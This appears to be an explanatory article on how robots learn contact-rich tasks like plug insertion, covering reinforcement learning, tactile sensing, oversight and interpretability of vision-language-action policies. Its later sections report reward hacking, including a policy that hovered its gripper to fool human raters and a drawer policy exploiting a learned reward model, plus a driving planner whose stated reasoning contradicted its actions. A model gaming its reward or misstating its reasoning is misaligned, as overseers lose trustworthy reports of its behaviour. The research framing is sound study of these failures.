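# Predicting and limiting what robots learn through touch and physical trial

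## How robots learn from touch and repeated physical trials

In robot learning, engineers train a machine's behaviour from data instead of writing it out as instructions. Some of the data comes from people who show the robot what to do, and the rest comes from the robot's own attempts. The robot acts, its sensors record the outcome, and training changes what it does next time. Attempts matter most for contact-rich tasks. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines these as tasks that need dynamic, sustained contact in which motion and force depend tightly on each other, such as pushing a peg into a hole or grinding a surface. The definition excludes picking up a box and setting it down, because the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed, and catching a ball, because the contact lasts only a moment.

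Engineers can find out what a conventional program will make a robot do by reading it, but a trained neural network has no comparable code to read. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical parameters and may come partly from trials whose course nobody planned. Anyone responsible for such a robot therefore needs other ways to predict what it will do, and to keep it within bounds when those predictions are wrong.

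### A robot arm and a plug

A robot arm with a two-finger gripper might have to push a plug into a power strip. Many times a second, the robot collects an observation, which might consist of camera images, joint angles and perhaps a force reading. A learned function, called the policy, turns the observation into an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. As the arm moves, the plug slides or jams, which changes the next observation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this loop and separates execution from training. During execution, new observations change the next action but not the policy's parameters, which change during training.

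A trial, also called an episode or a rollout, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Someone has to decide where it starts, when it ends and what counts as success. In the plug task of *Event2Reward* (2026), the robot starts with the plug already in its gripper and has at most 190 steps. A human operator judges the result, and only a fully seated plug counts as success.

The reward is a number that expresses this judgement, in the simplest case 1 for a success at the end of the trial and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning is training that changes the policy so that well-scored outcomes become more frequent. Formally, it searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

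J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 for a seated plug, a gentle insertion and one that bends the prongs score exactly the same. *FORTH* (2026) makes this point about a group of methods in which grip strength emerges from the task reward: the force in the logs is whatever the policy found sufficient.

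In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) carried out the plug example on real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. They began with π0.6, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. People steered the arms remotely for one to ten hours per task to demonstrate four tasks, including inserting a charger into a power strip and an Ethernet connector into its port. The robots then practised each task for 400 to 1,000 trials, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of recorded robot time. A person labelled every trial as a success or a failure and could take over the arm while it ran.

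The large VLA network stayed fixed during practice. Training changed only two small networks on top of it: a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and an actor, which edits the movements the VLA proposes. The actor's training raises the critic's estimate but adds a penalty, β times the squared distance between the edited and proposed movements, to keep new behaviour near the old. Setting β to zero reduced performance more than removing any other component.

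Practice made the policy about three times faster in the hardest phase of the charger and Ethernet tasks, where the original policy was already fairly reliable. On a harder task, driving a screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. More relevant here, practice also changed how the policy inserted connectors. Near the port, the original policy tended to approach, back off, readjust and try again. The practised policy pushed the connector straight in, and when that failed, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the connector, using the slight give in the parts to work it into the port. That movement was harmless and useful in this case, but it appeared in none of the demonstrations, so a reviewer who had watched them all would not have known to expect it.

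### Four sources of behaviour

Programming is the oldest way to get a robot to put a plug into a socket. An engineer specifies the positions and speeds, and perhaps a rule such as "descend until the wrist sensor registers 5 newtons, then search in a spiral". Other engineers can check the program line by line, but it tends to fail when the socket is not where the program assumes.

Imitation uses recordings of people steering the arm through the task instead of the rule. Training fits a policy to what they did, so the demonstrations give at least a rough picture of how the robot will behave. Xu and colleagues note that the quality and coverage of the recordings limit how well such a policy performs.

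A robot can also practise in simulation, where thousands of copies can run in parallel without damaging any hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulated policy usually receives information that a real robot can't sense directly, such as the exact friction of an object, so 23 of the 113 methods then train a second policy to reproduce the first using only camera images and joint readings. Training from demonstrations has grown faster, though, and accounts for 22 of the 34 methods from 2025.

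Practice on a physical robot involves real friction, so it doesn't depend on a simulator modeling friction correctly. Gao and colleagues note that it requires time, equipment, energy and human effort to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. This explains why researchers seldom start physical practice from scratch. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026), for example, combines demonstrations with live corrections for camera-guided insertion. After 20,000 steps of practice, its policy succeeded in 78% of power-plug insertions and 40% of needle-threading attempts.

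Current systems mix these sources. NVIDIA says its GR00T models, which control humanoid robots, learn from internet video of people and from remotely steered robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid whose lowest layer of control the company trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. A policy above that layer reads cameras and touch sensors. This mixture makes an odd movement hard to trace, because the movement could have come from a demonstrator's habit, a flaw in a simulator, or something that happened to work on a real robot.

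### What the sensors measure, and what a camera misses

Three kinds of sensor register contact. A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm and the hand and measures three forces and three twisting loads. If a plug jams during insertion, the push along its axis rises and a twist may appear, but the sensor measures only the total load, not how it is spread over the fingers. Joint-torque sensors measure the twisting load at each joint of the arm. With a good model of the arm's own weight and motion, a controller can use these measurements to infer contact anywhere along the arm, such as an elbow against a shelf, though usually less precisely than with a sensor at the point of contact.

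Tactile sensors cover the surfaces a robot touches with. Many consist of a grid of small sensing cells, or taxels, which in some designs register both pressure and the sideways drag that precedes a slip, according to EE World Online's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* Robotiq (2026), a Canadian gripper maker, sells fingertips with a grid of 4 by 7 cells and, by its own specification, slip detection 1,000 times a second. Another design, GelSight, uses a camera behind a soft pad to film how the pad deforms, so its output is an image. Some policies receive far less detail than the sensors record. *AT-VLA* (2026) passes on only the overall contact force, split into the part pressing into the surface and the part running along it.

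A camera records none of these quantities directly. The gripper often hides the plug as it reaches the socket, and even in a clear view, a plug resting on the faceplate looks almost the same as one pressed hard against it. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. *TacDyn-WAM* (2026) adds the stability of the contact to that list. Touch is sometimes enough without vision. Abuelsamen describes a robot hand that rotates objects with no camera, using 16 sensors that detect only whether they are touching something.

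Most vision-language-action models work from images and language, according to *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The GR00T models take camera video, an instruction and joint positions, and NVIDIA lists no touch input. Helix 02 is an exception, with cameras in the palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as light as three grams, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. In some cases, touch hardware is ahead of the models. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* describes a reference humanoid for researchers that has tactile five-finger hands and runs the GR00T software.

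The lag seems to come mostly from the data. *TAP-VLA* (2026) points out that the datasets used to pretrain VLAs contain no touch signals, and that touch recordings are scarce and differ from one sensor to the next. It draws the touch readings onto the camera image so that a network trained on images can use them. Other groups translate touch into the same internal format as text, add a touch-based correction to the output of a visual policy, or train a model to forecast contact. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, reports that touch improved vision-only VLAs across a range of contact-rich tasks. However, touch sensors wear as they rub against objects, and their calibration drifts, which adds a new source of failure to touch-based policies.

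A policy without touch input still gets some indirect evidence of force from the joint readings. If the arm pushes against something solid, the readings show that it has stopped short of the commanded position. The robot may also have a force sensor that sends data to a separate protective layer but not to the policy. An assessor has to ask about both the policy's inputs and any protective layer, since the inputs show only what the policy can react to.

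### One full training loop: RECAP

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop of physical practice for a whole VLA. The model is a version of π0.6 adapted for reinforcement learning, and the method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

Physical Intelligence's November 2025 announcement, π*0.6, compares the robot's training to how a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher shows the basics and then corrects mistakes, after which the learner has to practise. The robot first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many different machines, then from demonstrations of the target task, before going through a repeating cycle of three steps.

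The first is data collection. Robots run the current policy, people label each trial as a success or a failure, and in some trials an expert watches and takes over to correct a mistake. For box assembly each round consisted of 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with corrections. The labels determine the reward:

- −1 for every step before the last;
- 0 for the last step if the trial succeeded;
- a large negative number for the last step if it failed.

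The total for a successful trial is therefore minus the number of steps it took (the last step may not count), so faster successes score higher.

In the second step, a separate network called the value function learns to predict how much reward is still to come, based on the images and the instruction. For a trial that is going well, this means predicting how many steps remain until success. The predicted reward should drop when something goes wrong, and it does in the recordings the researchers show, including one in which a robot reaches into a refrigerator and tips over a water filter.

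The third step uses the value function to grade individual actions. The grade is the advantage:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value after those steps − value now.

In an invented example, the value function predicts success in 100 steps, so the current value is −100. The robot acts for 50 steps, and the new prediction is that 30 steps remain. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = +20, because the predicted distance to success fell by 70 steps in only 50. If the plug had slipped and 90 steps remained, the advantage would be −40. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold set for each task receive the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others receive "Advantage: negative". The policy then trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. During deployment, the label is always positive, which prompts the policy to choose the kind of action that accompanied better-than-expected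 progress in training.

Amin and colleagues automatically give human corrections the positive label, assuming that the expert chose well, though they acknowledge that an operator cannot guarantee this. They restart each round of training from the original pretrained network, using all the data gathered so far, because they found that this helps avoid drift over several rounds.

On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry, the final policy more than doubled the throughput (successful completions per hour) of the same model trained on demonstrations alone, and cut failures roughly in half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One policy made espresso for 13 hours. Another experiment targeted a single fault, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trials, the policy met the strict criterion 97% of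 the time. Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round of practice and doubled in the second, so the effect of one round was a poor guide to the next.

The company made these measurements itself, using its own robots and raters. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report in the peer-reviewed version, *π*0.6*, that they tested each policy in the setting where it had practised. The halved failure rate therefore applies to that setting, and it could differ in another kitchen or with another cardboard supplier. That version also includes a test on T-shirts and shorts of a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections. It did worse than the full method, which is some evidence that the robot's own attempts taught it things the experts' corrections did not.

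This reward does not include force, and the policy's inputs are three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers. Raters look for damage, so a damaged box can count against a trial, but they judge it only after the cardboard has bent. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model could eventually take over the labelling, which would save labour but introduce its own errors.

### Why contact makes behaviour hard to predict

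A robot arm moving through empty air is fairly easy to predict, because a slight change in the command changes the path only slightly. Zhang and colleagues explain that this stops being true at contact because the system switches abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, each governed by different equations.

A plug being pushed into a power strip moves freely, hits the faceplate, sticks and then slides, all within a second or two. The impact changes its speed within milliseconds. The prong then sticks as long as the sideways force stays below the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. With a coefficient of 0.3 and a downward push of 20 newtons, it holds until the sideways push reaches 6 newtons and then suddenly slides, perhaps into the slot and perhaps past it. A little grease on the plastic changes that threshold, and the camera will probably not show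 the grease. Two trials that begin a fraction of a millimetre apart can end with one plug seated and the other wedged against the rim.

Some of the difficulty would remain even with better measurement. Abuelsamen, citing a standard treatment of grasping, notes that for a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, the equations have no consistent solution in some configurations and more than one in others. Simulators therefore have to approximate, and each method of approximation loses some accuracy, robustness or speed.

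When a robot touches a hard surface, a small position error can produce a large force. In the simplest model, a controller that commands a position beyond the surface produces a force equal to the contact stiffness times the overshoot. At a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, an illustrative figure for a rigid arm against a hard socket, a one-millimetre error produces 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram load. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the same error produces one newton. A camera-guided policy can easily be off by a millimetre, and whether that matters depends largely on the stiffness. Engineers therefore often put a layer of impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring, between the policy and the motors.

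Timing adds to the uncertainty. The VLA in the plug experiments outputs one second of movement at a time, divided into 50 steps, and the robot may carry out the first 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, before the next observation has any effect. Many impacts and slips are over by then. What happens in the meantime depends on the low-level controller and the mechanics of the parts, so predicting the robot's behavior requires studying those along with the policy.

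This limits what a successful test can establish. When a task involves contact, a policy that seats the plug with the socket in one position, and again with the socket two millimetres to the left, may still fail at positions in between. *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) gives an example of how small a disruptive change can be. Its researchers put a board eraser under one side of a power strip, which changed the height and tilt of the sockets. In the trial they illustrate, the fixed policy kept trying for more than two minutes and never seated the plug. A version that adjusted some of its parameters as it ran succeeded after a failed first attempt. A single trial cannot give a failure rate, but a similar disturbance could easily occur in an ordinary office.

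### Two separate tasks: predicting and limiting

Overseeing such a robot involves two tasks. The first is to predict which movements the policy will make, how often it will fail and under what conditions. The evidence comes from the reward that shaped the policy, trials on real or simulated robots, and warning signs while it runs. The second is to limit what the robot can do even when the prediction is wrong, for instance by capping its force or blocking an action before it reaches the motors. A reliable cap would have limited the robot's force during the wiggle in the Ethernet port, even though nobody predicted that movement.

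Predicting what a robot will learn and limiting it are not fully independent tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, an Ethernet connector needs a firm, decisive push and tends to catch on the housing if contact is hesitant. A force cap low enough to make every conceivable movement harmless might also make the job impossible, so whoever sets it needs some idea of how much force the task requires and what that force could damage if misdirected.

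Both tasks also arise twice, first while a policy is learning and again when it is in use. Zhang and colleagues call safety in the first stage safe exploration and safety in the second safe execution. During learning, the policy keeps changing and has to try some actions whose outcome is still unknown. In use, its parameters may stay fixed while the surroundings change. Two policies can perform equally well in use even though one was riskier to train. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their Ethernet policy without letting it see the movements that the VLA proposed. It eventually performed as well as the full system, but it failed more often during training and occasionally fell into degenerate behaviour. A test of the two finished policies would have shown little difference between them, despite the greater risk to anyone standing near the first one during training.

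## How oversight differs between learning by contact and learning from text

Most existing frameworks for trustworthy AI address digital systems, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The most familiar of these systems is the large language model, a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text. Its overseers can store the output, read it, and run the same input again. All of this is harder with a robot that learns by contact, and some of it is impossible.

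### Training data, replay and mistakes

The text for a language model's initial training exists before the training starts, so a developer who worries about recipes for poison can search it and delete what turns up. Nobody can search a robot's practice data in advance, because the robot hasn't produced them yet. In the box-assembly training described earlier, a policy that tended to crush corners would have produced many records of crushed corners, which an overseer could have checked only afterwards. The difference is smaller for later stages of language-model training, since developers now also use reinforcement learning on the models' own answers.

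A person can read a model's draft of an email and decide not to send it. A robot's output is a list of numbers, such as a target position for each joint, and it takes effect within a fraction of a second, too soon for a person to review it. The numbers are also hard to judge without knowing the robot's situation. A command to move two millimetres down has little effect in the air, but it can make the robot press hard if the plug it is holding already rests on a faceplate.

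Exact replay is another method that works poorly for physical trials. With the parameters, prompt and random seed fixed, an engineer can usually get the same answer from a language model twice, apart from small numerical differences between runs, then change one word and see what happens. A physical insertion wears the plug slightly, and nobody can put it back in the gripper at exactly the same angle. Researchers therefore use simulators, where a computer can restore the starting scene. For *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 trials, nearly all simulated, to study the internals of robot policies. Their results on a physical arm come from batches of 26 and 50 trials.

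Text tests can run unattended overnight, but a physical test can break things. Yang and colleagues cite a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misread the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. A developer can correct a wrong answer in a chat before anyone acts on it, but correcting the taxi's software could not undo the harm to the pedestrian.

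Some physical errors also stay hidden until they are hard to fix. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, gives the example of a robot that makes a mistake early in a long task, such as misidentifying an object. Each step looks competent on its own, and the mistake causes no trouble until the robot touches something several steps later.

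### Words for what a robot has learned

Text is at least written in a language its reviewers understand. A physical skill may depend on knowing how hard to squeeze a particular bottle, which people do every day but can seldom put into words. Xinnuo Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) hold this kind of knowledge in a form that an outsider can extract. Xu used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property of an object from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output.

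For properties that vary by degree, the probe ranked pairs of objects, so guessing would be right half the time. Using the activations for the object's name, it picked the heavier object in about 69% of pairs and the more expensive one in about 80%. The VLAs were made by training vision-language models further on robot data, which made mass and fragility harder to read from those activations but made mass somewhat easier to read from the activations for the camera image. GPT-4.1 supplied the rankings used as correct answers. Its mass rankings agreed with measured weights only about 84% of the time, so the 69% partly reflects errors in the labels.

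Xu then made simulated containers heavier, as if someone had filled them, and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. One mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Most of the six policies tested lifted the heavy objects the same way as the light ones and succeeded less often. Three policies moved differently, but they were reacting to the new wording or the changed pixels. People lift heavier objects more slowly, and none of the policies did. The test is a little harsh, because the simulator gives every object the same low density and the policies had trained under those conditions. Still, an assessor who sees a robot handle an empty mug well has no reason to assume that its policy has any internal representation of heaviness.

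### What an overseer can inspect instead of each action

The plug experiments ran at 50 commands a second. At that rate, a reviewer who needed only one second per command would take 50 hours to approve an hour of movement. The arm would also have to wait for approval after each command, and a plug that stops halfway into a socket is in a different physical situation from one that keeps moving.

Overseers work mainly from records. A log of commands and joint positions shows where the arm fell short of its target and where a person took over. A force trace, which plots force against time, can reveal a spike during an insertion labeled a success. Video shows things the log and force trace miss, such as a hand near the gripper or a dented carton. Activations might reveal a problem before the movement does, but reading them is still a research topic.

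All these records depend on the machine that produced them. The same commands can produce a different grip once the finger pads have worn down. Yang and colleagues list disclosure of the hardware's state as a transparency requirement with no counterpart in digital AI.

### Robots that write a plan before moving

Some VLAs write a short text before they move, perhaps one sentence for every few seconds of motion, which is slow enough for an overseer to read. But the movement may not match the text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) show a robot told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. Its written plan correctly starts with the soup, but the arm picks up the cream cheese. When they trained on their smallest dataset and tested familiar tasks, the text was always correct, and most failures came from the movement.

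The researchers started with π0, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and trained it on demonstrations that Google's Gemini model had divided into steps, with a sentence for each step. They checked these annotations by hand. The resulting policy writes the full plan, the steps already done and the next step, then outputs movements until it switches back to writing.

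The check happens after each step is written and before the robot moves, and it doesn't require retraining the policy. For each new step, the policy generates ten candidate action sequences, which differ because the generation is partly random. A simulator runs each one to the end of the step. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then receives the text of the step and images from the start of the trial and the end of the candidate sequence. It returns 1 if the outcome fulfils the step and 0 if it doesn't. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

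Wu and colleagues ran 50 trials per task on variants of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They compared their method against the same policy without the check, plain π0, and a version of π0 in which a learned critic selects the movements. The table gives average success rates after training on their largest dataset.

| Test | Plain π0 | π0 with critic | Written plan, no check | Written plan with check |
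|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects swapped or added | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of known tasks | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The averages for new combinations hide large differences between tasks. Success at putting the tomato sauce and butter in the basket rose from 48% to 72% with the check. In the two tasks that involved milk, success with the check reached only 4%, and plain π0, which writes no plan, did better on both (14% and 24%). The check also didn't help on new combinations with the smallest training set, where success was 16% with it and 18% without. The check can only choose among ten candidate movements, so it can't help if all of them are bad.

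The set-up also favours the method because the simulator that forecast each outcome also ran the test, which made the forecasts practically exact. On a physical robot, the researchers say, the forecasts would have to come from a world model or a detailed digital copy of the scene. Their errors would probably be worst where objects touch. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when something blocked the view. Each of its answers took 7 to 10 seconds, but the delay averaged 347 milliseconds per step because the checks ran in the background and most steps needed no new one. Because GPT-4o saw only the start and end of each sequence, it could have approved one that scraped a plug hard across the faceplate on its way to the socket.

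### Whether the written reasoning drives the movement

Matching text and movement still doesn't show that one caused the other. A policy could compute its movement directly from the camera image and produce a fitting explanation alongside it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. For the last line of reasoning z, the camera observation o and the action a, their strict test of faithfulness comes down to

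p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′),

where do(z = z′) means that someone overwrites the line with z′. If a car's reasoning ends in "keep lane" and a tester changes it to "turn right", the car should turn right, and the image should have no other route by which to pull it back into its lane.

Their experiments use driving models, and the match was often poor even by a looser standard that checks only whether scene, reasoning and path agree. They scored planners on about 20,000 held-out driving scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge. The planner trained only for path accuracy passed every consistency check in 43.4% of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61.4% but slightly reduced accuracy. They also edited hazards into 66 scenes. In one, the planner trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The best planner gave both suitable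 reasoning and a suitable path in 7.6% of these scenes, against 4.6% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, or roughly five scenes against three. That gap is too small to rank the planners, but both scores are low. The hazards were AI-generated images of a kind that none of the models had trained on, which may partly explain the low scores.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side, using the kind of overwriting test the formula calls for on a simulated robot arm. The researchers gave a policy called DeepThinkVLA an instruction that named the wrong object, which lowered its success rate. Replacing its reasoning with the text it writes for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, so the text clearly steers the arm in this policy. Across a wider set of forty tasks, corrupting the reasoning did the most damage on tasks where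 language alone determined the goal.

A reviewer of a contact task can probably rely on a written plan for only part of the robot's behaviour. The plan can't give a socket's position to a fraction of a millimetre, so a plug-inserting policy has to get that from its sensors and could never fully pass the strict test. The text can specify which plug goes where, but how hard the robot pushes and what it does when the prong catches will mostly depend on the part of the policy that no text describes. Reviewers can easily check how much the text controls in a given policy by editing the plan and watching whether the arm follows.

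### Reading a policy's internals

If the text covers only part of the behaviour, the activations might cover more. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them over its activations while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was far weaker in two other vision-language-action models, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. On the physical arm, the researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials, the gripper closed on empty air or another block, then released at the old position.

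They conclude that these activations encode fixed coordinates in the workspace rather than the idea of an object to pick up. That may be partly right, but they overwrote late layers of the network that generates the movement, which comes close to writing in the movement itself, whereas in normal use the policy recomputes its activations from the current image. They also ran a simpler experiment that is easier to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, succeeded in 96% of trials on one group of tasks with an empty instruction, almost as often as with the real one, because the scene alone showed which task to do. A robot can therefore do what it was told without using the instruction. On tasks where one scene allowed several goals, success without an instruction fell to 12%.

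Other work uses probes to read information from a model's activations. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), linear probes can recover a robot's state and next action from VLA activations, but they recovered actions about a third less well on recordings from real robots than in simulation. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses probes to look for a signal of likely success in policies trained only by imitation. Such a signal could help a failure detector.

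Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that represent activations as a small number of active features, hoping that each feature will mean something to a person. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting clean concepts from a robot policy, and scores features by how well they align with events in recorded trials. Grant and colleagues found that when they averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action positions before passing them through the autoencoder, the reconstruction still captured more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The small remainder contained the information needed to distinguish approaching an object from gripping it. An overseer who relied on the overall accuracy figure would have missed this.

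The field is young. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how different changes to an instruction affect a VLA's internal computation. For now, these methods can suggest what to test on the robot but can't replace testing.

### Where robots are easier to oversee, and where the contrast fades

Instruments can measure force, speed and energy. Zhang and colleagues describe how engineers can turn a spoken rule, such as keeping the force on a cable below 5 newtons, into a formal limit that a protective layer enforces whatever the policy outputs. Because no instrument can measure whether a paragraph is misleading, developers of language models screen text with other learned models, which also make mistakes.

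This advantage applies only to harm that physical measurements can capture. A robot could put a metal bowl in a microwave and start it without exceeding any force limit. Kim and colleagues treat hazardous instructions and misread goals as a safety problem separate from excessive force. They also find that formal guarantees remain weak for long tasks with a lot of contact, so even harm that sensors can measure may be hard to rule out.

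Language models lose some of their advantages once they operate tools. A model with access to an email account or a database can send or delete something before anyone reads its output, and deleting a record with no backup is as irreversible as bending a prong. Engineers can still often require approval first, because a payment can wait a minute for a signature, and they can rehearse on a copy of the database, but neither option is available when a robot's plug is slipping.

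Many robot policies also contain a language model and inherit its faults. Kim and colleagues trace some physical failures to visual hallucination, where a model reports something that isn't in the image, and Wu and colleagues found that misleading associations between words and objects still caused wrong movements in their policy. Anyone testing such a robot has to test how it handles language as well as objects. Yang and colleagues treat the governance of physical AI as an extension of existing practice. In their scheme, software audits carry over unchanged, requirements for explanation need rewriting to cover decisions based on live sensor data, and hardware audits have no digital precedent.

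## Predicting behaviour from the reward used in training

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train simulated robots without writing a reward by hand. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one that came closer to the goal. They trained a reward model, which scores how well a trial went, to predict these choices, and the policy then practised with those scores as its reward.

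In a grasping task described in OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, the policy learned to hold the gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, attributes this to the single camera view. Hovering in the right spot takes no skill with the fingers, and a judge watching from one angle couldn't tell it from a real grasp. The OpenAI researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which stopped this particular trick.

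This is usually called reward hacking, where a policy scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. Hand-written rewards are also vulnerable to it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions a block-stacking robot whose reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. The robot can raise that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

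During training, the reward is the only information a policy gets about what people want. Anyone who knows roughly what the policy does now and how the reward scores each behaviour can therefore make a fair guess at what it will do more often later.

### Which behaviours become more frequent

Many training methods include a penalty like the one in the plug experiments, which keeps the policy near its starting behaviour. They maximise

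average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different trials have shifted. The best possible policy under this trade-off follows a simple rule:

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(reward/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. A smaller β reduces the penalty for change, which makes the optimisation stronger.

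In an invented example, a robot must open one particular drawer. It succeeds in 17.2% of trials, opens the wrong drawer in 14.1% and achieves nothing useful in 68.7%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20. Multiplying each percentage by e^(score/β), with β = 0.5, gives 17.2 × e^1.2 ≈ 57, 14.1 × e^1.1 ≈ 42 and 68.7 × e^0.4 ≈ 102. The fourth column below shows these values rescaled to sum to 100%.

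| Outcome | Score | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.60 | 17.2% | 28% | 64% | 94% |
| Wrong object | 0.55 | 14.1% | 21% | 32% | 6% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 68.7% | 51% | 5% | 0% |

At first, success and opening the wrong drawer both become more frequent, even though the reward model correctly scores success higher. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent whenever its average score is above the average for all trials, which is 0.32 here. Opening the wrong drawer is above that average because the many trials in which the robot fumbles score lower.

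The results are worse if the reward model scores opening the wrong drawer slightly higher than opening the right one. With a score of 0.65 for the wrong drawer and everything else unchanged, success still rises to 27% at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.02 it falls to 9%, and the robot opens the wrong drawer nearly every time. A team that stopped at β = 0.5 would see an improvement and have no obvious reason to worry.

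### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The starting percentages in that example come from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which measured them on a simulated arm that had learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open. A trial counted as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't do that and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

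The researchers then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using 5,040 trials per run. The reward came from Robometer, a published reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of a trial and the written instruction. As a control, they ran the same training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator records exactly. They also tested a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test trials per policy.

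| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered images (explained below) | +14.1 | +1.9 |

All five training runs with plain Robometer raised both outcomes. The small rise under the simulator's measurement is within the margin of error. Since the robot, the task and the training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

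The success figure also somewhat overstates the improvement. Over eight Robometer runs, the robot also opened the upper drawer in about half of the additional successes. Successes in which it left that drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the simulator's measurement.

Another problem with the recommended recipe is that opening the wrong drawer can end the policy's penalties sooner than opening the right one. The recipe penalises the policy for every step and ends the trial once Robometer's estimate passes 0.6. In a related set of trials, this test stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it stopped the failures about 60 steps sooner on average.

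Luo and colleagues next ran the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet and no further training, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. After training on the simulator's measurement, wrong-object failures were 10.0% and success was 20.0%. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that Robometer training led to more of them, but uncertain how many more.

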